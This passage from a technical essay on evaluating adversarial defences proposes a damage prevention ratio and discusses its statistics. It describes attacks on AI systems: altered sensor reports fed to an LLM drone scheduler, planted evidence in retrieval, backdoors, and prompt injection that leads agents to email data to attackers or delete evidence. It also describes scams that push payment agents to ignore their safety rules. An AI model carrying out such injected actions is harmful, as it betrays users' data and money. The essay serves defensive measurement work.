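Health economists face the same problem when they divide a treatment's extra cost by the extra health it brings. In *Economic evaluation*, Abbott, Wilson and colleagues (2022) warn that a negative result can mean either a cheaper treatment that works better or a more expensive one that works worse. They recommend plotting the two differences on a graph. For a defence, the damage L_A − L_0 goes on the horizontal axis and the prevented loss L_A − L_D on the vertical axis. The DPR is then the slope of the line from the origin to the point. The two 50% results in the table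 lie on the same line, but on opposite sides of the origin.

### Averaging over attacks

Suppose an evaluator tests the parcel robot against its usual attack and a much weaker one.

| | L_0 | L_A | L_D | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Attack 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | −200% |
| Total | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 71.6% |

The mean of the two ratios is −62.5%, which suggests the defence is harmful. Adding up the losses and then dividing gives the pooled ratio, 0.58 / 0.81, or 71.6%. The pooled ratio is also an average of the two, but it weights each ratio by its attack's damage. Attack 1 did 0.80 of the 0.81 total damage, so it gets almost 99% of the weight.

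The pooled ratio is the share of all the damage from these attacks that the defence prevented. The mean of ratios is the average share prevented for an attack picked at random from the list. An operator usually wants the pooled ratio, but with losses weighted by how often each attack is likely to happen. If attack 2 were a hundred times as common as attack 1, the weighted pooled ratio would be (0.60 − 100 × 0.02) / (0.80 + 100 × 0.01), or −78%, and the operator should switch the defence off.

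Pooling losses across tasks requires a common scale. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues scores robot-arm tasks from 0 to 1 and movement tasks from 0 to 1,000, so adding raw scores would give the robot-arm tasks almost no weight. Taking the mean of the ratios, as they do, avoids this, but it lets a task with hardly any damage change the result a lot. Dividing each score by its maximum before pooling avoids both problems.

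*RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how often robots get back on course after something goes wrong, reports two averages. The first gives every test scenario equal weight, so common types of failure count for more. The second takes the average within each of nine groups of failures, then gives the groups equal weight, which makes a weakness in a rare group easier to see.

More data doesn't make the mean of ratios reliable when the damage is close to zero. Suppose the attack and the defence both do nothing, and the evaluator measures L_0, L_A and L_D in separate, equally noisy runs. The DPR is above 50% whenever L_D is closer to L_0 than to L_A, which happens half of the time, so the median DPR is 50% even though the defence is useless and the attack harmless. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that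 the mean of many Cauchy values is no more precise than a single value.

Franz also simulated cases where the average denominator was clearly above zero but individual denominators could still be close to zero. The mean of the individual ratios was biased, and increasing the number of measurement pairs from 20 to 500 made its confidence intervals less reliable. Trimming the extreme ratios reduced the scatter but not the bias.

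### The worst attack and the curve over budgets

An evaluator can report the DPR for the worst attack instead of an average, but should choose the attack that causes the most loss. Attack 2 has the lower DPR, but the defended robot fails 23% of its tasks under attack 2 and 40% under attack 1. An attacker who wants the robot to fail would choose attack 1 whether or not the robot is defended, so the DPR to report is 75%.

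A single attack budget can also mislead. Suppose the evaluator tests the parcel robot at four limits on how much each pixel may change.

| Budget | L_0 | L_A | L_D | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −50% |
| 4/255 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 8/255 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 16/255 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 6% |

The defence works well up to 8/255 but has almost stopped working by 16/255. The pooled ratio for all four budgets is 48%, but it would have been 75% if the evaluator had stopped at 8/255. A summary over budgets therefore depends heavily on where the range ends. Zhang and colleagues publish performance curves for undefended controllers and summarise each by the area under it, which depends on the range in the same way.

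The damage shrinks to zero as the budget approaches zero, so a curve of the DPR is erratic at small budgets. Plotting L_0, L_A and L_D against the budget is safer, because the reader can see both the damage and how much of it the defence prevents.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

All three losses come from a limited number of runs, so each has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. L_A appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and its errors partly cancel. If the evaluator measures the three losses in separate runs and the damage is well above zero, the standard error of the DPR is roughly

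√((1 − DPR)² s_A² + s_D² + DPR² s_0²) / (L_A − L_0)

where s_A, s_D and s_0 are the standard errors of the three losses. Errors in L_A matter least when the DPR is close to 1.

With 100 runs in each condition, the parcel robot's standard errors are 0.04 for L_0, 0 for L_A and 0.049 for L_D. The DPR has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so its 95% interval is about 61% to 89%. For attack 2, the damage is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.057, so 100 runs are too few to tell whether the attack does any harm.

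The zero for L_A is too optimistic. The undefended robot failed all 100 attacked runs, but a robot that fails 97% of the time would also fail all 100 in about one experiment in twenty.

Pairing the runs can reduce the error a lot. The evaluator uses the same random seed, and so the same starting layout, for the clean, attacked and defended runs. A hard layout then raises all three losses, and subtracting one loss from another removes much of the effect. The table shows the loss of each run for four seeds.

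| Seed | L_0 | L_A | L_D | Damage | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mean | 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The DPR is 6/8, or 75%. The standard error of the damage is 0.82 with pairing, but would be 1.73 if the same losses had come from unrelated runs.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For paired runs, it works like this:

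1. Draw as many seeds as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds may come up twice and others not at all.
2. Take all three losses for each seed drawn, and add up each column.
3. Calculate the DPR from the three totals.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For example, drawing seeds 2, 2, 4 and 1 gives totals of 14, 42 and 23, and a DPR of 19/28, or 68%. Four seeds allow only 256 equally likely draws, so we can list them all instead of sampling. The 95% interval runs from 61% to 84%, which is too narrow because four seeds are too few to tell how much other seeds might vary. Franz found that bootstrap intervals were slightly too narrow with fewer than 15 pairs.

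To compute error bars by resampling, the evaluator has to resample independent units. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) tested a walking robot in 36 physical conditions with three seeds each. The robot's default gait gave the same result for every seed, so the study reused 36 baseline results in 108 comparisons and warned readers not to count them as 108 runs. It then resampled whole conditions, keeping each condition's three seeds together. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026), on repairing AI agents' mistakes, had several failures from some tasks, so it resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's failures together, and recalculated the pooled rate in each of 10,000 resamples.

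Resampling can't produce an outcome that never occurred in the data. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compared attacks on AI agents with long histories and on fresh ones. One model resisted every attack in both conditions, so every resample gave a difference of exactly zero. The study labelled the resulting interval "degenerate" instead of presenting it as precise. The parcel robot's 100 failures out of 100 would cause the same problem for L_A.

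### Fieller's interval

The statistician Edgar Fieller found a different method in the 1940s. It tests each possible value r of the ratio separately. If r is the true ratio, then the prevented loss minus r times the damage should average zero over many seeds. The test statistic is

T(r) = (ȳ − r x̄) / √(s_y² − 2r s_xy + r² s_x²)

Here x̄ is the mean damage, ȳ is the mean prevented loss, and s_x and s_y are their standard errors. The covariance of the two means, s_xy, includes the effect of L_A appearing in both. The interval contains every r for which T(r) is too close to zero to rule r out.

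With four seeds, the usual cut-off for T at 95% confidence is 3.18. Testing r = 40% means subtracting 0.4 times the damage from the prevented loss for each seed, which leaves 2.8, 0.6, 4.0 and 3.8. Their mean is 2.8 and their standard error is 0.78, so T is 3.6. This is above the cut-off, so 40% is outside the 95% confidence interval. Solving for the values of r where T is 3.18 or −3.18 gives an interval from 46% to 93%, twice as wide as the bootstrap's.

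The interval can also be unbounded. As r grows, T(r) approaches −x̄/s_x, which depends only on the damage. If the mean damage is less than 3.18 standard errors from zero, the test can't rule out even very large positive or negative ratios.

Suppose a weaker attack on the same seeds does damage of 3, −2, 4 and −1, and the defence prevents 2, −1, 1 and 0. The means are 1 and 0.5, so the DPR is 50%. But T(r) stays within 0.77 of zero for every r, so Fieller's interval contains every number. The mean damage is zero or negative in 76 of the 256 bootstrap draws.

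von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the possible cases with the graph of damage against prevented loss. They draw an ellipse around the measured point to show its uncertainty, and then the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. The slopes of those lines are the limits of the interval. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, where the damage is zero, a vertical line fits the data and the slope has no limit. If the ellipse covers the origin, every line fits.

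When the ellipse crosses the axis but misses the origin, the interval has a gap in the middle. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer treatment that costs an estimated $348,024 per extra year of life, with a 95% interval printed as −372,322 to 102,390. The estimate falls outside that range, which makes sense if the two numbers are the edges of the gap and the interval contains every value below −372,322 or above 102,390. The treatment clearly costs more, but it may not lengthen life at all.

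An infinite interval is the correct result when the damage could be zero. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method which always gives finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level allows. The ordinary bootstrap is one such method, but Franz considers it safe for 95% intervals if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator's value. A variant that bootstraps T instead of the ratio can produce unbounded intervals, and Franz prefers it to Fieller's method when the data are far from normal.

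*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that finite intervals can be valid if the denominator is known to exceed some positive amount, but only up to a confidence level that depends on that amount and the sample size. An evaluator rarely knows such a minimum for the damage in advance.

von Luxburg and Franz also offer a simpler method, which is to calculate a 97.5% interval for the damage and another for the prevented loss, then divide every value in the second by every value in the first. The result has at least 95% confidence, but it ignores the tendency of the two quantities to rise and fall together. For the four original seeds, it runs from 13% to 229%.

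### When to report absolute losses only

A workable rule is to publish a DPR only if the measured damage is positive, at least three times its standard error, and large enough to matter. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish the losses and their differences without a ratio. Attack 2 would need about 29,000 runs in each condition for its damage to reach three standard errors. Even then, a precisely measured DPR of −200% would represent only two extra failures per 100 runs, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how much damage is enough to justify reporting a ratio.

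Other fields have similar rules. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission*, a study of heart patients, replaces the ratio with a difference in money if the ratio is negative or if the 95% interval for either part includes zero. This is stricter than necessary for a DPR, because if the damage is large and the prevented loss is close to zero, a DPR near 0% correctly describes a defence that does nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on detectors of prompt injection, doesn't estimate how severe a detector's misses are if there are fewer than ten.

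Franz warns that if researchers publish only the ratios with bounded intervals, the true confidence level of those intervals can be arbitrarily low. The evaluator should therefore set the rule for which ratios to report before seeing the results, and publish the losses for every attack, including those without a ratio. Weak attacks can also stay in the pooled ratio, because their small damage has little effect on it.

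### What to publish

A reader can recompute a DPR from three average losses, but needs the losses from individual runs to recompute its interval. A full report would include:

- L_0, L_A, L_D and L_D0 for every attack, budget and task. The drone-scheduling study, *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, also gives the clean cost, L_D0 − L_0, as a separate figure called the "defense tax".
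- The exact loss, with its units and any weights, caps or calibration.
- How the attacker optimised against each system, and for how many steps.
- The number of runs, their seeds, and which runs share a seed, a task or a baseline.
- Whether the evaluator averaged the losses or the ratios, and with what weights.
- The method behind each interval, what it resampled and how many times.
- The rule for leaving out a ratio, and the cases it removed.
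- A file with the loss from every run.

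## How the ratio compares with accuracy and attack success rate

Most papers on defences report robust accuracy or attack success rate (ASR), not a damage prevention ratio (DPR). Often the choice of metric doesn't change which defence ranks first. If error rate is the loss and the attack does any damage, the defence with the highest accuracy under attack also has the highest DPR, because the undefended model's accuracies are the same for every defence. The two rankings can differ only if the evaluator measures a different loss or uses different undefended models for different defences. ASR can rank defences differently from both, because an attack can fail to achieve its goal and still do harm.

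### Scores built from accuracy and attack success

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of clean inputs and 30% of attacked ones. With a defence, it is right on 85% of clean inputs and 66% of attacked ones. In the table, an attack succeeds if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and is assumed never to do the reverse.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence accuracy improvement | Acc_D − Acc_A | 36 points |
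| Robustness merit, as in Sun and colleagues | Acc_D − Acc_A | 36 points |
| Robustness merit, as in Chen and colleagues | accuracy after the attack − accuracy before | −60 points undefended, −19 defended |
| Attack deterioration | 1 − accuracy after / accuracy before | 66.7% undefended, 22.4% defended |
| Average defence rate | 1 − ASR with defence / ASR without | 66.5% |
| DPR | (Acc_D − Acc_A) / (Acc_0 − Acc_A) | 60% |

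Mahmood and colleagues used the first score to compare their nine image defences. They advise readers to judge it against the undefended model's accuracy under attack. If that accuracy is still 99%, an improvement of zero is acceptable. At 85%, an improvement of 10 points may be good, and at 40%, a defence should add at least 25. This is an informal way of dividing the improvement by the damage. For a model with a clean accuracy of 95%, adding 10 points at the 85% level would prevent all of the damage, and adding 25 points at the 40% level would prevent 45% of it.

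The two graph surveys define robustness merit differently, but both credit their definition to Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network against Evasion Attacks*. Sun and colleagues' version looks more plausible, because Jin and colleagues wanted a graph network that outperforms ordinary ones both with and without an attack, and showing that requires comparing two models. The other version would also nearly duplicate attack deterioration, which already compares one model's accuracy before and after the attack.

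In the survey by Chen and colleagues, attack deterioration counts only the nodes that the attack could have affected. In a typical two-layer graph neural network, a changed link can't influence a node more than a few links away. Suppose accuracy is 80% throughout a 1,000-node graph, and an attack cuts it to 40% on the 100 nodes it can reach. The deterioration is 50% on those nodes but only 5% over the whole graph. If a defence brings accuracy on the reachable nodes back to 60% and doesn't change the other predictions, the DPR is 50% on either set of nodes, because the unaffected nodes cancel out of both the accuracy lost and the accuracy recovered.

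The survey's formula for the average defence rate, given earlier, has the wrong sign. *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the original paper on the measure, treats a higher rate as better and reports mostly positive rates. Against a gradient-based attack on a network of political blogs, for example, the rates run from 0.00% to 62.41%. The table therefore reverses the sign of the survey's formula.

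With ASR as the loss, this corrected rate equals the DPR if the attacker's goal never occurs without an attack. In the example it is higher than the DPR from accuracy (66.5% against 60%) because, like the own-baseline reduction, it leaves out the 5 points of clean accuracy lost to the defence. Some of the published rates may also be unreliable, because two of the defences that Chen, Wu and colleagues tested smooth the model's gradients. The paper describes this as gradient masking, and it makes an attack that follows gradients a poor test of those defences.

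### A combined score for backdoors

Researchers who study backdoors often want one number for both protection and clean accuracy. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, use the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A second score, the robust improvement rate (RIR), uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of images carrying the attacker's trigger that the model still labels correctly.

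Suppose a backdoored classifier is right on 93% of clean images. When the trigger is present, it gives the attacker's label on 95% of images and the right label on 4%. A defence changes those two rates to 5% and 50%, and lowers clean accuracy to 91%. The DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2, or 0.94, and the RIR is (0.46 − 0.02 + 1) / 2, or 0.72. The DPR from error rates is (50 − 4) / (93 − 4), or 52%. The DER is so high because it counts the 45% of triggered images that now get some other wrong label as full successes.

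A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. So does one that raises the attacker's success rate from 60% to 90%, because the formula replaces negative improvements with zero. The second defence would have a negative DPR if it also lowered accuracy on triggered images.

Both scores also rest on an unstated assumption about how common attacks are. If no negative values are replaced, the RIR equals one half plus the expected gain from the earlier break-even calculation when half of all inputs are attacked. In the example, that gain is 0.5 × 0.46 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.22. If only 1% of images carried the trigger, the gain would be 0.01 × 0.46 − 0.99 × 0.02, or about −0.015, and the defence would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

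Wu and colleagues found that disabling a backdoor often doesn't restore the right answer. They tested 12 attacks and 16 defences on four sets of images and counted the triggered images that got neither the attacker's label nor the right one. Such images became more common as the number of possible labels rose, from 10 in the easiest set to 200 in the hardest. They suggest that the right label is harder to recover when there are more candidates.

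Ordinary mistakes explain part of the gap. On the 200-label set, the model in this comparison is right on only 57.81% of clean images even when nobody has tampered with its training, so a perfect defence would still leave a gap of about 42 points. The DPR subtracts the clean loss, so it doesn't count those mistakes against the defence. But ordinary mistakes can't explain the whole pattern, because the gap was larger on a set of 43 types of road sign than on the 10-label set, even though the model is more accurate on the road signs (98.11% against 93.65%).

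### Comparing with the best known defence

Unforeseen attack robustness (UAR), which Kang, Sun and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a different kind of denominator, based on the accuracy of reference models trained against the type of attack being tested. The evaluator adds up a model's accuracy at several attack budgets, divides by the sum of the best reference model's accuracy at each budget, and multiplies by 100.

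Suppose a model's accuracies at three budgets are 80%, 50% and 20%, and the reference accuracies are 90%, 75% and 60%. The UAR is 100 × 150/225, or 67. An undefended model with accuracies of 60%, 10% and 0% would have a UAR of 31, although its DPR is zero by definition, so UAR doesn't measure prevented damage. It is useful for checking whether a defence built for one attack also works on others, since a low score means that specialised training would have done much better.

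### A defence that blocks the attacker and doubles the damage

The drone-scheduling study from October 2026, *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, has the clearest case of attack success and damage moving in opposite directions. In its simulation, three drones collect data from twenty ground sensors. A language model receives a report of each sensor's backlog, battery and link quality, and chooses which sensors the drones visit next. Each run is scored by the number of data packets lost because a sensor's memory overflowed or a transmission failed.

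The attacker multiplies or divides numbers in the report by three, so some sensors look more urgent than they are and others look less urgent. Each run lasts 30 time slots. The researchers ran every condition with the same 30 random seeds, so each defence faced the same random arrivals of data. The average cost was 39.93 without an attack and 124.97 with one, so the damage was 85.04.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Average cost under attack | DPR |
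|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.066 | 124.97 | – |
| Provenance check | 0.001 | 223.97 | −116% |
| Schedule validator | 0.069 | 93.10 | 37.5% |
| Provenance check and validator | 0.000 | 165.50 | −48% |
| Provenance check and fallback scheduler | 0.002 | 89.37 | 42% |

The provenance check uses a cryptographic tag to detect whether anyone has altered a report on its way to the language model. It detected every altered report and the attacker lost control of the schedule, but costs rose by 79%.

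When the system rejected a report, it used the last one it had accepted. The attacker altered every report, so the stored one was never updated and the language model kept planning from old backlogs. This did more harm than the attacker's false numbers had done.

The choice of loss changes the result drastically here. The attacker's exact schedule would occur by chance in one slot in 8,000. Taking that rate as the clean level, the study calculates that the detectors removed 98.7% of the attacker's control in excess of chance. This calculation is the DPR formula with attack success as the loss. With packets as the loss, the same formula gives −116% for the same runs of the provenance check.

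The schedule validator checks whether the proposed schedule would leave any sensor unvisited for more than 18 slots, and if so sends a drone to the reachable sensor that has gone longest without a visit. It also limits how many visits any two sensors can take up, but no schedule broke that limit. It doesn't look for attacks. The validator found a neglected sensor in 59 of 900 slots, and fixing those schedules removed 37.5% of the damage, even though the attacker got the exact schedule they wanted about as often as before.

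### What the fallback changed

The fallback scheduler takes over when the system has rejected more than 60% of the last five reports. It is a simple program with no language model, and it ignores the incoming report. It sends drones to sensors within reach, favouring those that have waited longest and had large backlogs in the last accepted report. Adding it to the provenance check raised the DPR from −116% to 42% but barely changed the attack success rate.

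The fallback was in control for 93.3% of the slots, so this is mostly a result about the simple program. The researchers never ran the fallback for a whole mission without an attack, so the study doesn't show how much of the remaining excess of about 49 packets comes from the attack and how much from the fallback being a worse scheduler. The fallback also isn't clearly better than the validator. Their ratios differ by less than the standard error of either, which is about 7 percentage points for one and 6 for the other if the runs are treated as unpaired.

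A stronger attacker controls the part of the system that writes the reports, so its false reports carry a valid tag. A second detector compares the reported link quality and battery levels with values predicted from the drones' routes and past visits. It cut the attack success rate from 0.070 to 0.002, but raised the cost from 126.37 to 220.07 for the same reason as before. The fallback brought the cost down to 89.63.

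The study also tested a subtler attacker with the same access, who keeps every change small enough to pass the checks. Against all five layers of defence, this attack had an average cost of 43.23, which would give a DPR of 96% if used as the defended loss. The cruder attack had a cost of 89.63 against the same five layers, even though the detectors always catch it, for a DPR of about 42%. The 42% figure is the one to use, because an attacker who wants the operator to lose data has no reason to avoid detection.

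An attacker who planted a false record in the language model's memory succeeded in 1.6% of slots, the highest rate for any attack on the full set of defences. But the average cost was 38.00, no worse than with no attack.

The researchers found that combining detection with reuse of the last accepted report is worse than no defence, but they don't conclude that detection is harmful in general. They did not test alternatives such as replacing a rejected link-quality figure with an estimate from the drones' known routes. The simulated area was small, 100 metres on each side, and the results come from one language model.

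### Catching planted evidence without recovering performance

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (November 2026) distinguishes how many malicious items a filter catches from how much lost performance it restores, which papers on filters often treat as the same thing. The system in the study finds sentences relevant to a claim, and a classifier then labels the claim as true, false or something in between. The attacker used a language model to write five misleading sentences for each claim in the training data. The test evidence was clean, so the harm came from what the classifier had learned.

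Planted sentences made up 7.4% of the evidence in LIAR-RAW, a set of claims with six possible labels, but up to 35.2% of the evidence the system retrieved. RAWFC, which has three labels, was less vulnerable. In two single-run tests, planted sentences made up 17.4% of the retrieved evidence on both sets, and F1, the study's performance score, fell by 24.0% on LIAR-RAW and 12.3% on RAWFC.

Each defence filters 20 retrieved sentences down to 10. The table gives the share of planted sentences removed and the share of lost F1 recovered. These results are for the larger of two retrieval models, averaged over five seeds.

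| Defence | LIAR-RAW, caught | LIAR-RAW, recovered | RAWFC, caught | RAWFC, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD | 70% | 80.1% | 86% | 72.0% |
| TrustRAG | 54% | 70.3% | 72% | 72.6% |
| SCOD | 57% | 54.2% | 78% | 42.7% |
| RAGDefender | 38% | 3.3% | 29% | 0.1% |
| Word-based filter | 27% | 4.4% | 17% | −116.3% |

GLAD is the study's own defence. It combines SCOD, which removes sentences that differ in meaning from the others retrieved for the claim, with a filter that detects unusual vocabulary. TrustRAG and RAGDefender are earlier defences.

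On RAWFC, SCOD caught more planted sentences than TrustRAG but recovered much less performance. I wouldn't rely heavily on that comparison, because the attack did too little damage for a reliable ratio. It lowered F1 by only 0.041, from 0.574 to 0.533, and the spread between seeds implies a standard error of about 0.024 for that drop if the runs were unpaired.

The LIAR-RAW results are more reliable, because F1 fell by 0.133 with a standard error of about 0.009. TrustRAG again caught slightly fewer planted sentences than SCOD but recovered more of the lost F1. With the smaller retrieval model, TrustRAG caught almost the same share (55%) but recovered only 46.7% of the loss. RAGDefender caught more than a third of the planted sentences with either model but recovered less than a tenth of the loss. The detection rate was still somewhat useful as a guide to recovery, since GLAD was the best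 on both measures on this dataset.

Detection rates don't count the honest evidence a filter removes. Removing 10 of the 20 sentences at random would catch half of the planted ones on average. The word-based filter caught at most 27%, so it must have removed honest sentences at a higher rate than planted ones. On RAWFC, this made the classifier perform worse than it did with no filter. The filter was still useful when combined with SCOD, where it improved GLAD's detection.

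GLAD had little effect on clean evidence, where F1 changed by at most 0.012. With the smaller retrieval model, its recovery on RAWFC was 138.8%, which the researchers treat as full recovery plus noise. They warn that their attacker knew nothing about the defence. An adaptive attacker could copy the vocabulary of honest evidence, so all the recovery figures may be too high.

### What accuracy does better

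Accuracy has advantages over a DPR based on another loss. It always lies between 0% and 100%, so one extreme input can't dominate the result. Making the model less confident also doesn't by itself improve accuracy, whereas it did improve cross-entropy in the earlier temperature example.

Robust accuracy is also easier to compare between papers, because it doesn't depend on an undefended model. Suppose one laboratory's defended model is right on 70% of attacked inputs, and its undefended model is right on 95% of clean inputs and none of the attacked ones. The DPR is 70/95, or 74%. Another laboratory's defended model is right on 72% of attacked inputs, and its undefended model is right on 85% of clean inputs and 40% of attacked ones. The DPR is (72 − 40)/(85 − 40), or 71%. A buyer who expects attacks should prefer the second defended model, although its DPR is lower.

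Researchers can sometimes prove that no change within the budget will alter a model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that have both a correct answer and such a proof, and no future attack within that budget can push robust accuracy below it. Chen and colleagues recommend more work on such proofs, partly because experimental results can depend on settings, random starting points and even hardware.

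The lower bound that a proof puts on the DPR is less stable than the certified accuracy, because it also depends on the attack on the undefended model. Suppose the certified accuracy is 50% and the undefended model is right on 90% of clean inputs and 10% of attacked ones. The bound is then 50%. If a stronger attack reduces the undefended model's accuracy to 0%, the bound rises to 56%, while the certified accuracy stays at 50%.

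### Does removing 99% of the harmful changes count for nothing?

One complaint about worst-case accuracy is that it can fail to reflect a great deal of progress. Suppose 1,000 different changes to each image would fool a classifier, and a defence makes 990 of them harmless. The other ten still work, so worst-case accuracy is 0% with or without the defence, which seems harsh given that the defence stopped 99% of the harmful changes.

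Switching to the DPR doesn't help by itself. If the attacker always finds one of the ten, L_D is 1 and the DPR is also 0%. Whether it helps depends on how the attacker searches. Suppose the attacker picks from the original 1,000 at random, with repeats allowed, and can see whether each try worked.

| Tries per image | Attack success rate | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
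| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | almost 0% |

Security researchers usually reply that an attacker needs only one change that works. Attackers can also use the model's gradient to guide their search, practise on their own copy of the model and share what they find, so they may reach one of the ten on the first real attempt. This is why Carlini and colleagues define robustness by the worst change within the budget.

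The "99%" also depends on how the evaluator samples image changes, since real ones don't come in a list of 1,000. A defence might stop nearly all random changes and still miss the ones that a gradient attack finds first.

I think the reply is right for an attacker who can practise in private. The complaint is stronger if each try is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught, and then the evaluator should publish attack success for a stated number of tries. A camera that locks after three failed attempts to fool it is a reasonable example, as long as the attacker can't buy the same camera and test it at home.

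Measuring the attacker's effort also gives a defence credit for partial progress. Both graph surveys list the average number of links an attacker changes per attack. If a defence raises the number needed from one to five, the attack takes more effort, even though worst-case accuracy at a budget of ten links could be 0% with or without the defence. Chen and colleagues point out that adding a link in the real world can take more or less effort than deleting one, so a simple count may misstate the attacker's effort.

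### Which measure to report

Robust accuracy is the natural choice for comparing finished classifiers whose mistakes are all about equally harmful. A buyer needs to know how often each classifier will be right, and the damage a defence prevented in some other model is mostly irrelevant to that.

Attack success rate suits cases where the attacker's goal is itself the harm, such as getting a face-recognition lock to open for a stranger. It should be reported with a measure of ordinary performance, because attacks on a lock that never opens have a success rate of zero.

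The DPR is most useful to an operator deciding whether to add a defence to an existing system, particularly when some failures cause much more damage than others. The loss should be whatever the operator is trying to avoid, such as lost packets.

An evaluator should report both attack success and the DPR whenever a defence responds to a suspected attack by rejecting something, replacing it or shutting it down. If attack success is low and the DPR is negative, as with the provenance check, the detector may be working well, but the response needs to be improved. If attack success stays high while the DPR is positive, as with the schedule validator, the defence is limiting the damage, but the attacker still has as much control as before, which could matter later. For example, a drone operator who counts only lost packets might not notice an attacker who wants to silence one particular sensor.

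## Measuring prevented harm in language models and agents

An attack on a language model has no obvious loss to measure, whether it is a prompt injection, discussed earlier, or a jailbreak, in which the attacker words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. Most papers on these attacks report a success rate, but a damage prevention ratio (DPR) needs a number for how bad each outcome was. Researchers have used graded scores for how harmful or useful an answer is, the severity of an agent's actions, the money lost, and the share of the user's own tasks left undone.

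### Two defences and a severity scale

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on an undefended system. Thirty-six succeed with a severity of 1 and four with a severity of 10, so the total harm is 36 + 40 = 76. Without an attack there is no harm, so the DPR is the share of the 76 that a defence prevents. Defence X stops the 36 mild attacks and defence Y stops the four severe ones.

| Defence | Successes left | Fall in success rate | Harm left | DPR | DPR if the top severity is 5 |
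|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 90% | 40 | 47% | 64% |
| Y | 36 | 10% | 36 | 53% | 36% |

X is far better than Y by success rate but slightly worse by harm. If the severe attacks have a severity of 5 instead of 10, the total harm is 56 and X is well ahead on both measures. The runs are the same in both cases, so the ranking by harm depends on the severity scale.

The four severe attacks do more total harm than the 36 mild ones only if each severe attack does more than nine times as much harm as a mild one. A buyer who is sure which side of nine the true ratio falls on can choose a defence without knowing the exact ratio. Evaluators should therefore publish how many attacks succeeded at each severity level, so that readers can apply their own weights.

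### Grading an agent's actions

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports such counts. It grades each run by the worst thing the agent did, from L0 (no harm) to L6. Permanently deleting the user's file is L3, emailing data to the attacker is L4, and giving somebody lasting access to a file is L5. L6 is a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as sending data out and then deleting the evidence. A program assigns the level from the agent's log and counts only actions that advance the attacker's goal, so the clean loss is zero by construction.

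The tests took place in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, a calendar and files. Of four models, only GPT-4o mini ever took a harmful action. Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions, cut the benchmark's success rate from 48% to 40%. These are the levels reached in 50 runs with and without it:

| | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
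| No defence | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Spotlighting | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

The levels are only ranks, so a DPR requires weights. The next table tries four sets.

| Weights for L3, L4, L5 and L6 | Harm without the defence | Harm with it | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 35 | 31 | 11% |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 138 | 125 | 9% |
| 4, 8, 16, 32 | 288 | 288 | 0% |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1,304 | 2,344 | −80% |

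Owiredu-Ashley concludes that spotlighting reduced the number of successful attacks but made the worst cases worse. The counts fit this, but only one run reached L5 or L6 without the defence and three did with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Almost all of the −80% comes from a single extra run at L6.

The weights matter much less when a defence stops nearly everything. In a separate test with 55 runs per condition, a filter that removed the agent's dangerous tools cut the success rate from 40% to 0%. One run still reached L4. The agent could no longer send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead. The benchmark didn't count this as a success because it checked only for an email. The DPR is 96% with any of the four sets of weights.

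### Counting money

Financial harm can be measured in money instead of on a severity scale. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates scams against AI agents that can make payments. A language model plays the scammer, who might pretend to be the user's mother at a hospital and ask for ¥50, then ¥500, then ¥3,000. The simulation records each payment.

On 160 tasks in Chinese, the small model Qwen3-8B lost an average of ¥3,536 per task. The study tested three defences. OPRO uses another model to write a safety prompt, SRFT trains the model on its own good responses, and META-SEA trains it by trial and error against a scammer that keeps revising its scams. In a second version of the attack, the scammer also tells the model to ignore its safety rules. The table shows the relative fall in success rate and the DPR calculated from the average losses.

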